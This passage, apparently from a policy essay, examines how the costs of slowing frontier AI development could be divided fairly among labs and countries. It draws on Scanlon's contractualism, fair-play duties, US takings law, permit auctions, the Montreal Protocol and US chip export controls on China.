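Governments also have practical reasons to treat companies as if they had claims. Companies hold legal rights and know their own circumstances, and a government can hardly interview every worker and user. The Institute for Progress says plans for moving resources out of dangerous research should preserve the commercial viability of AI companies. That is sensible while the companies provide something useful, but it doesn't mean the public has a duty to keep every company in business.

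### Scanlon's test

The principles considered so far specify what to measure. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers a way to check the result against the objections of those who lose. On his view, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. A person can reasonably reject a principle if it burdens her more heavily than some alternative would burden anybody else. Only individuals can object, each on her own behalf, and many small complaints don't add up to outweigh a large one.

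Suppose an open-weight lab is six months behind the leader when the government orders every developer to stop, with no end date. This case tests the principle that everyone must halt where they are when frontier AI becomes dangerous.

The lab's workers stand to lose their jobs and its investors their money. Their more pointed complaint is that the leader is allowed to keep selling abilities that the lab is not allowed to build. Since models with those abilities already exist, stopping the lab from building them doesn't prevent any wholly new ability. The lab bears a heavy loss because of how far its development happened to have progressed by a particular date.

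Others would object to exempting it. Members of the public could say that the exemption exposes them to a danger they don't face from the leader, because an open model can't be withdrawn after an accident and a closed one can. The leader's employees could say that stopping work only let a rival overtake them. Employees of a closed lab equally far behind could ask why their lab got no exemption.

The rule-maker then has to look for alternatives that would leave everyone with smaller complaints.

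1. A ceiling at the leader's present level lets all trailing labs catch up but not overtake. This meets the complaints of the workers at all three companies, though not that of the public.
2. The same ceiling, with a ban on publishing weights until the safeguards pass a test, protects the public better. The lab's remaining loss is a delay in releasing its model in the way its business requires.
3. A freeze with a fixed end after, say, six weeks costs the lab much less than an open-ended one.
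4. A freeze with payments to those who lose most leaves the lab behind but reduces the harm to its people.

If the second option would protect the public about as well as a freeze, the lab's workers can reasonably reject the freeze. They can't reasonably reject the second option, because a delayed release is a lighter burden than the danger strangers would otherwise face. In an emergency, however, there may be no time to build a reliable test or inspect every lab, so a freeze may be the only workable choice. The lab would then have to accept the freeze, but could still insist that it be short and have a review date.

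The test becomes awkward when the danger is unlikely but enormous. Suppose an exemption would add 1 in 10,000 to everybody's chance of dying. American regulators value safety measures at roughly $13 million for each death avoided, so this risk is valued at about $1,300 per person. A researcher who loses a job loses far more. If we discount complaints by their probability and compare them one at a time, the researcher's complaint outweighs anyone else's, although the total risk to 8 billion people is valued at more than $10 trillion.

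In his 1998 book, Scanlon did not discount complaints in this way, so someone killed by the catastrophe would have a stronger complaint than anyone who lost a job. But without a discount, it is hard to explain why we may fly aeroplanes over people's houses. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), defends discounting but allows other moral reasons, including the number of people at risk, to outweigh the result. A designer who uses Scanlon's test should probably do the same. The test is good at identifying heavy burdens that could easily have been avoided, but it is a poor guide to how much risk of catastrophe a government should tolerate.

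### The duty of fair play

A lab might accept that a limit is reasonable and still prefer that others bear it. In *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955), H. L. A. Hart explained why this is wrong. People who restrict their liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited from theirs. John Rawls developed the idea into a duty of fair play. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he added that the duty applies only if the arrangement is just and the person has voluntarily accepted its benefits or taken advantage of its opportunities.

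When Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, its rivals gained time to catch up. This did not oblige them to stop, because Anthropic was acting alone and there was no joint enterprise whose rules they could follow. If several developers agreed on a cap and kept to it, that reason would not apply to a developer that stayed outside and used the time to overtake them.

Nozick thought even this would not be enough. He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street for a day. Although you have enjoyed listening from your window, he argued, you aren't obliged to give up a day when your turn comes, because people can't create obligations by handing out benefits that nobody requested. George Klosko replied in *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992) that some public goods, such as national defence, are so important that we may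 presume everyone wants them. He argued that those who receive such a good must do their part, provided the benefits to them outweigh their burdens and the burdens are fairly divided.

Protection from an AI catastrophe seems to be a good of this kind, at least for people who believe the danger is real. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible will deny having received anything. The duty is clearer when a developer actively takes the benefits of others' restraint. If the open-weight lab recruits customers because the leaders have slowed down, builds on safety research the leaders had to publish, and rents their older models for its own research, it can hardly say that they forced these benefits on it.

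Rawls and Klosko both make the duty depend on fair terms, so the lab doesn't have to accept whatever terms the others have agreed. A lab facing a 15% share cap could acknowledge that it should restrain itself and still refuse a cap that cuts a larger fraction of its research than of the leader's. It should then be ready to say which limit it would accept.

The duty also binds leaders. In a full pause, the leader keeps its rank because the trailing developers hold back. It therefore benefits commercially as well as from the shared safety, and has reason to give something back, for example by paying more of the costs or accepting a stricter limit when research resumes. The consortium also benefits from the shared safety, but its 10 units add so little risk that the others can fairly excuse it, as long as they excuse everyone in the same position.

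### Developers who were already cautious

Grandfathering can easily conflict with the Institute for Progress's criterion that policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious labs. Suppose two companies each used 600 units of compute for capability research, and one voluntarily halved its use last year. If the government gives each company a quarter of what it used last year, the company that made no cut gets 150 units and the cautious one gets 75.

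The cautious company loses once when it holds back and again when the government bases its allowance on that restraint. Other companies will see this and avoid holding back while a rule is under discussion. *Grandfathering* (2019), a review of environmental policies, finds that the practice removes users' incentive to cut back before regulation arrives.

Basing burdens on ability to pay can also be unfair to parties that took care to limit the harm they caused. In Page's example, Australia would pay more per person than Germany because its income per person was slightly higher in 2006, even though from 1900 to 2004 it had emitted about 580 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each of its present inhabitants, compared with Germany's 890. Caney would ask less of a rich party that developed cleanly than of one that polluted. Both can object that a levy weakens incentives and limits their freedom, but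 the polluter can't also argue that it came by its wealth justly. Similarly, a developer that gained its lead by skipping safety tests has lost one of the arguments for keeping it.

A regulator can avoid most of the penalty by choosing the reference period well. It could use average compute over several years, end the period before the government announced the rule, and leave out any documented pause. Without such a correction, a six-week pause could lower a company's recorded research for the year by up to 12%. The regulator should ask for evidence from the time of the pause, such as a published decision or compute logs, because a company that was short of chips may later describe the delay as caution.

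Restoring what a cautious developer gave up removes the penalty for caution, but adding a bonus is harder to justify. A company with a three-month lead and plenty of income can afford to hold a model back, while a challenger that did the same might lose its funding. Much of the bonus would therefore go to companies that were already ahead. Any bonus should depend on safeguards that a small lab could also adopt.

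## Compensating developers who lose most

Even a well-chosen principle leaves some developers with heavy losses. When burdens are divided according to contribution to the risk, the challenger still gives up three quarters of its research. A government could offer it some compensation, but paying for every loss would reward developers for having built dangerous systems and spend public money on investors who knew the risks.

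### When a government owes compensation

A developer's claim to compensation is strongest when it loses something for other people's benefit. Suppose a regulator requisitions half of the consortium's computing time to test the leader's models. The consortium created none of the danger and everybody gains from the tests, so taxpayers or the leader should bear the cost. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the US Supreme Court justified compensation on the ground that government should not make a few people carry burdens that belong to the public as a whole.

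A developer that only has to stop endangering people has no such claim. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the same court refused to compensate a brewer after Kansas banned alcohol, although his brewery lost most of its value. If a leading developer's safeguards can't contain its next model, it has no right to train that model, and a government can forbid the training run without compensating it. This holds even though nobody knows exactly how dangerous a training run will be, just as an official may close a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing without paying the owner for lost tolls.

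The open-weight lab's case in a general freeze falls between those of the consortium and the brewer. The government stops the lab from building abilities that the leader already sells, which spares the public from having to inspect the lab first. The lab therefore has a fair claim to compensation for part of its loss, at least once the freeze has lasted longer than an inspection would have taken.

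Developers have a weaker claim to compensation when their investors could have foreseen the loss. Suppose a data centre will be worth $100 million if no limit arrives and nothing if one does, and the chance of a limit is 20%. It is worth $80 million on average, so nobody should spend $90 million to build it. But if the government promises full compensation, the owner gets $100 million either way and builds it. Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro described this problem for land in *The Taking of Land* (1984). A warning should weaken claims only if it is fairly specific, because otherwise a government could escape every claim by announcing that it might one day regulate anything.

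A government may also pay a developer it owes nothing, to avoid years of lawsuits or to stop the developer from moving abroad. The amount then depends on what the developer could gain by refusing. Such payments go to whoever can cause the most trouble, usually the leading developer, so they do little for the developers who lose most.

### What American law would require

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The closest precedent for a rule that idles computers is the US Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close within 60 days, to free equipment and miners for more useful metals. The order exempted small mines and lasted until June 1945. For some months owners also needed permission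 to sell certain machinery. The government estimated that it might owe $30 million to $60 million. The Court held that the government owed nothing, because it had not occupied or used the mines and the restriction was a temporary wartime measure. Justice Harlan dissented, arguing that even a temporary taking required payment.

The result changes when the government takes over the property. In 1943 it seized a coal mine to avert a strike, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) that the owner was entitled to compensation. So a government would probably owe a developer nothing for switching off its chips for a while, but would have to pay if it ran its own safety tests on them.

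A developer could reply that wartime limits on gold mines are a poor guide to peacetime limits on chips. *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) weakens this argument. Planners had stopped nearly all building on some land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months, and the Court held that a temporary ban is not automatically a taking. But it suggested that courts should be sceptical of bans longer than a year.

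A permanent ban carries more legal risk. David Lucas bought two beachfront lots in 1986, and South Carolina barred him from building on them two years later. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a rule that removes all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, unless existing property or nuisance law already forbade that use. But the Court also wrote that owners of personal property ought to know that a new rule might make it worthless, at least if its only productive use is sale. Chips are personal property, and they would rarely become worthless anyway, because the owner could use them to serve customers or sell them.

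Courts would then probably apply the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), which weighs the size of the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. According to *Per Se Non-Takings*, commentators often observe that governments do much better under this test than under fixed rules. *TakeTok*, a legal comment on the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban, applies the test to foreign web services and concludes that the government need not pay compensation for banning them. The outcome for AI is still hard to predict. The National Law Review reports a suit over a county's moratorium on data centres in which the plaintiff claims both a total loss and a taking under *Penn Central*.

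Side conditions could cost the government more in compensation than the idling itself. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court required compensation when the government made raisin growers hand over part of their crop. An order to donate 25% of a company's compute to safety non-profits would look similar. The AI Futures Project would let companies publish their own safety research instead, but publication can destroy trade secrets, which the Court treated as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

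Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, expects more disputes of this kind because AI companies often have no legal protection for their methods except secrecy. xAI has sued over a California law that requires developers to describe their training data. In March 2026, a federal court refused to block the law, since xAI had not shown that such general descriptions threatened any secret, and xAI appealed. Musser advises legislators to send claims to arbitration first. A court is then less likely to strike down the whole statute, and the government pays only for secrets that turn out to have had value.

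American law would therefore probably let a government idle the open-weight lab for months without paying it anything, even if fairness called for payment.

### Cash and auction revenue

Cash is the simplest form of compensation. Taxpayers can fund it, or the government can charge the leading developers, who gain most from a freeze. The recipient can spend the money on whatever it needs, including chips to use when the limit ends.

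The amount of compensation is hard to set because some losses can't be verified. Suppose a 15% share cap frees 75 of the open-weight lab's units, the lab pays $1 million a year for each under a long contract, and it finds customers for only 25. An auditor can read the contracts and confirm a loss of $50 million a year, but nobody can check a claim for $500 million in lost profits from a model the lab never built.

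Competitive bidding sometimes reveals true losses. When Germany closed hard-coal power stations, it asked owners to bid the payment they would accept. In the first auction, in 2020, it paid about €66,000 per megawatt on average, although the maximum was €165,000. A handful of AI developers could collude more easily than power station owners could, and the lowest bids would probably come from those doing the least dangerous research.

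A government that sells permits could return the revenue to trailing developers. Suppose it sells 250 permits at $2 million each and developers buy them in proportion to their past research. If it then returns the $500 million to developers in equal parts, those that bought fewer permits than average receive more than they paid.

| Developer | Pays for permits | Receives | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
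| Leader | $300 million | $125 million | −$175 million |
| Challenger | $150 million | $125 million | −$25 million |
| Open-weight lab | $45 million | $125 million | +$80 million |
| Academic consortium | $5 million | $125 million | +$120 million |

Equal free permits would have the same effect if they traded at that price. But with an auction, the government can leave the leader out of the refund or require recipients to spend the money on safety. The payments shrink if the permit price falls. If the government bases refunds on past research, the leader receives the most.

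In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) want tradable allowances to reward efficiency, partly because the cost of compute has marginalised academics and smaller companies. That would help those groups, but more efficient training also lets every developer make more progress under a cap on compute. felipecalerof proposes a progressive tax and would spend the revenue on reducing risks and helping society adapt. The tax would start only above a certain amount of research compute, so small developers would not have to pay and then wait for a refund.

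### Public compute and paid-for audits

Governments already provide computing power to researchers and small firms at public expense, and could expand these programmes to compensate them for a compute limit. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) describes the main American programme, the National AI Research Resource pilot, in which federal agencies share supercomputers and 26 corporate and non-profit partners contribute resources such as cloud credits. In August 2025 the pilot offered roughly as much computing power as 5,000 H100 chips. California's SB 53 set up a body to plan a public cluster called CalCompute but did not build one. Britain's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 chips, and the government plans to increase national AI research capacity twentyfold by 2030.

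The European Union spends more. Its supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, has about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, according to Nagar and Eaves. Researchers use the machines for free, and companies may join if they publish their results. The EU also planned 15 "AI Factories" by 2026, with nine new supercomputers, to serve start-ups and industry as well as universities. JUPITER, a EuroHPC machine in Germany, has about 24,000 chips.

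Public compute can produce serious models. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of BigScience, a research collaboration that trained an openly licensed language model on public supercomputers. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the whole American pilot would need about 19 months to perform 10^26 FLOP, while JUPITER would need four. The pilot is therefore far too small to compensate a challenger. A machine as large as JUPITER would need the same limits as a private one.

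Public compute also achieves little if a share cap applies to it, so the law would have to exempt it.

If a levy on revenue funded audits, large developers would pay most of it and small ones would avoid a fixed bill. But this wouldn't help a lab whose main loss is research it isn't allowed to do. Auditors may also be lenient if their funding depends on the industry's goodwill.

### Access to models and a share of later profits

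A leader can compensate others by giving them access to its models, which takes little beyond computing time. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, suggested that the American programme host large models so that academics could study them. Such access suits the consortium, which wants to test models more than to compete with them.

Giving a rival access to a leader's model can defeat the purpose of the limit. As Musser explains, a company that sees only a model's inputs and outputs can train a smaller model to imitate it at far lower cost, a technique called distillation. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, partly because there would be less to distil. A leader could forbid distillation, but a rival that obeyed would get much less from the access,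 and one that cheated would speed up the development the limit was meant to slow.

The same idea appears in plans for international agreements. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing AI resources and technology could persuade countries behind the frontier to join a safety treaty. Some leading countries might also like this because it could enlarge their market. But recipients may not use shared technology as intended. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test in 1974. Sharing finished services, such as medical or teaching systems that run in a supervised data centre, would be safer than sharing model weights or chips.

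If compensation came from a share of later profits, the leading developer would pay only if it succeeded. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI firms promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. A government could direct some of this money to developers that a limit had held back. But the money would come too late for a start-up with 18 months of cash, and recipients would have a financial interest in the leader staying dominant.

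Forcing firms to contribute is legally harder. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, argues that Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to take 50% of the stock of major AI firms would plainly be a taking. An ordinary tax on profits would avoid most of that problem.

### More time, and permission to continue

A phase-in period costs the treasury nothing. The open-weight lab's allowance might fall from 90 units to 60, then 30, then 15, which would give it two years to renegotiate contracts and find customers. Meanwhile, the public bears the extra risk, and competitors that already comply lose ground. Phasing in works well for paperwork but is a bad way to introduce a limit on dangerous models, because a lab could train one in the first year.

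Letting developers continue low-risk work also needs no public money. Under the AI Futures Project's plans, this work is mostly selling access to existing models, which helps the leading developer most. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would allow safe, narrow AI while restricting research on more capable general models. That would help a small lab that specialises in, say, protein structures, but not one whose only product is a general chatbot.

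felipecalerof would go further and raise a company's research cap if it presents an approved safety case, a documented argument that it can manage faster progress. This gives developers a reason to invest in safety. Small labs might need help to prepare such a case, and every lab would have an incentive to describe its riskier work as harmless.

### How compensation can backfire

Paying people to stop doing something dangerous can encourage them to start. Under the Kyoto Protocol's carbon market, factories earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas produced as waste in making a refrigerant. *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?* (Wara, 2007) estimated that buyers would spend about €4.7 billion on reductions that should have cost less than €100 million. *Perverse Effects of Carbon Markets* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) found that Russian plants produced waste gas at unprecedented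 rates once they could earn credits for destroying it.

An AI developer could similarly announce a reckless training run to get paid for cancelling it. A regulator can reduce this temptation by compensating developers only for the cost of stopping, such as unavoidable rent on chips, and only for projects that began before anyone proposed the rule.

Exaggerated plans are harder to exclude, because a challenger may honestly believe it was about to overtake the leader. One solution is to sell firms insurance against a pause before one happens. A firm that declares its research programme worth $2 billion would pay twice the premium of one that declares $1 billion, so exaggeration would cost money every year. Firms would still over-insure if they thought a pause was more likely than the premium implied.

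Helping a slightly more careful developer can also increase the total danger. Its rivals may respond to the stronger competition by cutting precautions, and the developer's extra care may not make up for that.

Payment in chips is especially risky during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if compute keeps growing, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, even though the capability gap has not changed. For example, a project that needs 10^26 FLOP would take about 290 days with 10,000 chips but 145 days with 20,000, which would halve the time other countries have to discover it and respond.

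### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the fullest precedent for paying others to accept a limit. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of these chemicals per person each year could delay the first controls by ten years. In 1990 governments added the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the agreed extra costs of compliance, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory, but not lost profits.

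The treaty's 2016 Kigali Amendment covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the older chemicals but warm the climate. Controls began in 2019 for developed countries and in 2024 for most developing ones, and will begin in 2028 for the rest, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

Richer countries have put roughly $5 billion into the Fund since 1991. Its budget was $540 million for 2021 to 2023 (IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks*) and a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026 (KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions*, 2026). In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier budgets (Ozone Secretariat). The treaty's expert panel had estimated that at least $1.23 billion was needed (allAfrica's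 *Rwanda*). A developer that relies on promised compensation should therefore want the money set aside before the limit takes effect.

Compliance has been very good. Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, and almost all have met their first HFC targets. The Fund isn't the only reason, because the treaty also restricts trade with non-members. Some factories have not complied. In 2019 scientists traced new emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, to eastern China, and atmospheric measurements still show more HFC-23 emissions than governments report.

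An AI scheme could also copy the Fund's safeguard against opportunism. The Fund does not pay to convert factories that began using HCFCs, an earlier group of refrigerants, after 21 September 2007. The HFC rules are weaker in one respect, because they set most developing countries' allowances partly by their consumption from 2020 to 2022. A country could therefore earn a larger allowance by using more HFCs after it had agreed to cut them.

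Cheap substitutes, which already existed for many uses of HFCs in 2016, made all this easier. A factory that switches to ammonia still sells refrigerators. In Brazil, some companies have gone on to convert more product lines with their own money, according to Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*. An AI lab that gives up frontier research has no equivalent product to switch to, and much of its loss is its position relative to competitors, which new equipment can't restore. Delay was also safer for ozone, because a developing country that used CFCs for ten more years added only a little to a slow problem. An AI developer might need only a few extra months to build a catastrophic model.

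Substitutes also allow the payments to end. allAfrica reports that the Fund's estimated needs will fall to between $600 million and $700 million for 2033 to 2035, as factories finish converting. But a developer under an AI limit would keep losing out for as long as the limit lasted, and its claim for compensation could grow each year as better chips and algorithms made the forbidden models cheaper to build.

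## Dividing limits between countries

The Montreal Protocol's fund pays countries to obey limits they have already agreed on. Governments have no such agreement for AI, and no authority above them can impose one. A company that dislikes its allowance can lobby or sue, but it will usually obey because a government can fine it or close it down. Nobody can do that to the United States or China. Each will join an agreement only if it prefers the terms to staying out, and each can leave later.

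Governments also have fears that companies don't. A lab that falls behind loses customers, but a government may worry that a rival country will use better AI to break into its networks or win a war. When one state acts to make itself safer, other states feel less safe and respond in kind, which political scientists call the security dilemma. A government may therefore reject a limit that is generous in economic terms because it fears for its security.

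States represent people, so equal shares per person make more sense between countries than between companies. If governments divided the world's training compute by population, the United States would get about 4%, and China and India 17% or 18% each. The US government would never accept this. Equal shares per person are more plausible for the benefits of AI, or for votes on safety rules, because a small fraction of the compute for a frontier training run is useless.

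### American and Chinese positions

In his September essay, Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states allows, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed further. He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible" (TechRadar, *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*). He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In November Amodei repeated that the United States should seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", and he welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents.

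This plan puts part of the burden of America's caution on China. If American labs slow down by six months and export controls slow Chinese labs by the same amount, the gap between them doesn't change, but Chinese developers bear half of the total delay without having agreed to any of it.

China's commerce ministry quickly called the essay proof that the United States wants hegemony in AI. It also accused Washington of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry" when it rejected American complaints about distillation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times wrote that the real aim was to uphold "Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" and exclude China from governing AI, as NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reported.

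Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, made the best argument on the Chinese side. In People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), he called it contradictory to say that pacing needs China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the lead over China. The same report quotes Amodei as hoping his measures would widen that lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, if Washington wants cooperation on safety while restricting China's compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

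Amodei could answer that he would prefer a verified agreement and wants the lead only in case one proves impossible. This is coherent, but it gives Beijing little reason to negotiate unless the controls would loosen in return, and he has said they should not. Chinese officials also have their own interests, since they would like to buy the chips. Stan noted that the ministry treated an executive's blog post as though it were White House policy. The White House disagreed with half of it. President Trump supports staying ahead of China but dismissed the calls to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

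### What an American slowdown would cost

In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published an analysis of what would happen if the United States slowed down alone. It estimates that Chinese developers are about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work.

The smaller figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American labs often use their best models internally for months before that, so ChinaTalk's author would add about two months to the estimated lead.

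The leading American labs have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. The Institute for Progress calculated that, if capabilities keep growing with compute as they have in the past, this advantage should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. It also estimated, partly from experiments DeepSeek ran when it released its R1 model, that distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months.

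ChinaTalk thinks the total benefit of following is a little larger, and compares it to cycling behind another rider, which takes less effort. A lab that trails by a few months knows which methods have worked, and can buy specialised training data far more cheaply once the leaders have moved on to newer sets. The rest of the benefit comes from espionage and gossip at conferences.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a share cap would shrink the American lead. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If a 15% cap cut American capability research to a quarter of its present level, the United States would lose two doublings, and its lead from compute would shrink over time from 13 months to about six and a half. If Chinese labs still made up half of the remaining lead by following American labs, roughly three months would remain.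 This agrees with ChinaTalk's conclusion that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead under compute limits, but probably not all of it.

Delaying model releases would be a smaller sacrifice. If learning from American models saves Chinese labs six months, and American labs hold their models back for an extra six months, the Chinese labs also lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the balance between them may hardly change. Customers everywhere would wait longer for better models. American labs would lose revenue, although ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to their Chinese competitors.

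So "unilateral" restraint would burden both countries. American developers would lose income and part of their lead, and Chinese developers would lose some of the help they now get for free. Chinese developers have no claim to compensation for that loss, because no one is obliged to provide them with a rival to copy. The estimate also suggests that the US can regulate its own companies without first getting China's agreement, which removes a common excuse for not regulating them.

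The estimate of how much distillation helps is the weakest part of this, because few experiments bear on it. It may also be going out of date. Anthropic says early evidence shows its new defences have cut the data distillers can harvest by 90% to 99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, the American lead should grow towards 13 months, but Chinese labs would then depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow them less. People who favour pacing sometimes count both the longer lead and the full effect of a slowdown on Chinese labs, even though the defences that lengthen the lead also weaken that effect.

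A slowdown by the United States alone would also be short. The AI Futures Project thinks it could gain at most a year or so, compared with years or possibly decades under an international agreement. The group would let American companies speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. That limits the risk to the United States, but Beijing would have to plan for a sudden restart as well as the slowdown.

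### How large a lead is enough

A country with a lead in AI can use it to proceed more cautiously only if it is willing to give up some of that lead. Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI policy at GovAI, doubts that anyone in Washington is willing. On a recent visit, several people told her that tighter export controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing AI development. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

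She explains that Americans don't judge the lead by model capabilities alone. When tests show that Chinese models are months behind, people point to China's engineers, electricity or data as reasons it will soon catch up. She argues that these advantages are mostly exaggerated or irrelevant over the length of a slowdown. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so labs in both countries train largely on the same text.

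If she is right, a government that says "get ahead first" will say it again after every gain. David Sacks cited a lead of six to nine months as a reason for haste, saying that "every month counts" (quoted by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours in *China's AI runs on American chips*). He could say the same of a twelve-month lead, since China might close that too. A rival that sees the gap widening also has more reason to hurry. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

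Qian's evidence about motives is thin, since it comes largely from conversations in one city, and some people have named a figure for the lead they have in mind. Anthropic wrote in its scenarios for 2028 that the United States and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead", but it did not say that they should slow down once they had it. A government that intends to use its lead for safety could show this by announcing in advance how large that lead must be and what its labs would do on reaching it. Until the United States does so, Chinese officials have good reason to doubt that a larger American lead would bring any American restraint.

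### Export controls as a limit without consent

Chinese developers already face a limit on training that they had no part in setting. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, and a year later it stopped Chinese companies from ordering them through overseas affiliates, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). Many of these companies then rented computing time in foreign data centres, especially in Southeast Asia.

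On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this as well. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that provides more than a certain amount of compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese ultimate parent. According to another ChinaTalk article, the limit equals about 760 H100 chips. At the speed per chip assumed earlier, 760 chips would take about a year to perform 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to perform 10^26, so the limit is high enough for modest models but not for frontier ones.

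The rule also covers chips that are already in place. The owner of a foreign data centre needs US government permission to start renting them to a Chinese company above the limit (*BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, National Law Review, 2026). Some operators that already rent chips this way must have permission by 17 February 2027. The rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank videos or products, and it doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States.

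ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips supply about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of its frontier compute, which is the compute it can use to train its most advanced models. Each tenth of this rented compute that the rule stops would set China's frontier compute back by a little more than a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half would set it back five or six months. The delay depends heavily on enforcement, because officials have stated no criteria for granting licences and middlemen may find ways around the rule.

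A delay in compute can differ in length from the resulting delay in capability. If each doubling of compute advances progress by about three months, losing a third of its compute sets a lab back by roughly two months. The setback would be larger if Chinese labs had planned to rent much more compute in future years, and smaller if they could still learn from American models.

The rule also divides the loss unevenly within China. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have stockpiles of chips and other sources of income, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and must keep releasing models to raise money. A person familiar with Moonshot said that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute, as Lin reported in *US Curbs On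 Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. The controls have hardly affected firms that only build AI into their products.

A government is normally free to decide what its companies sell, and it doesn't owe a rival power the means to build weapons. This is a strong defence of the original chip controls, but a weaker one for controls on chips that somebody in Malaysia has already bought. Commerce says that its 2023 rule already banned renting to Chinese companies, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule did not expressly say so, and that renting had appeared to be lawful. Owners who invested on that understanding have the kind of claim that Bovens thought deserved some respect. They may comment on the new rule until January, two months after it took effect.

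The rule has an obvious gap as a safety measure because its text gives Chinese labs no way to earn more compute by improving their safeguards, so careful and careless labs face the same limit. In 2025 China's foreign ministry defended the country's "right to development" against earlier controls, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025). Washington would have a better reply if it offered licences to labs that met a published safety standard. Some American officials would object, correctly, that better safeguards don't stop a rival's army from using a model. But if that is the reason for the rule, its purpose is military advantage, and Washington shouldn't present it as a shared sacrifice for safety.

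The Chinese labs also have no duty of fair play to respect a limit they never agreed to, so they can hardly be accused of breaking a promise when they look for another supplier. Alibaba is training its next models on chips it designs itself. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that Beijing can also retaliate by withholding rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. Each round of controls gives China more reason to build its own chip industry, and once it succeeds, Washington will have much less to offer in exchange for a Chinese limit.

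### Countries outside the contest

Most countries have no frontier AI lab and have added almost nothing to the danger. They would still suffer from a large cyberattack or an engineered disease, and poor countries with weak hospitals and old computer systems would probably suffer most. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, asks whether these countries will have any say if the United States and China set the pace of AI development between themselves.

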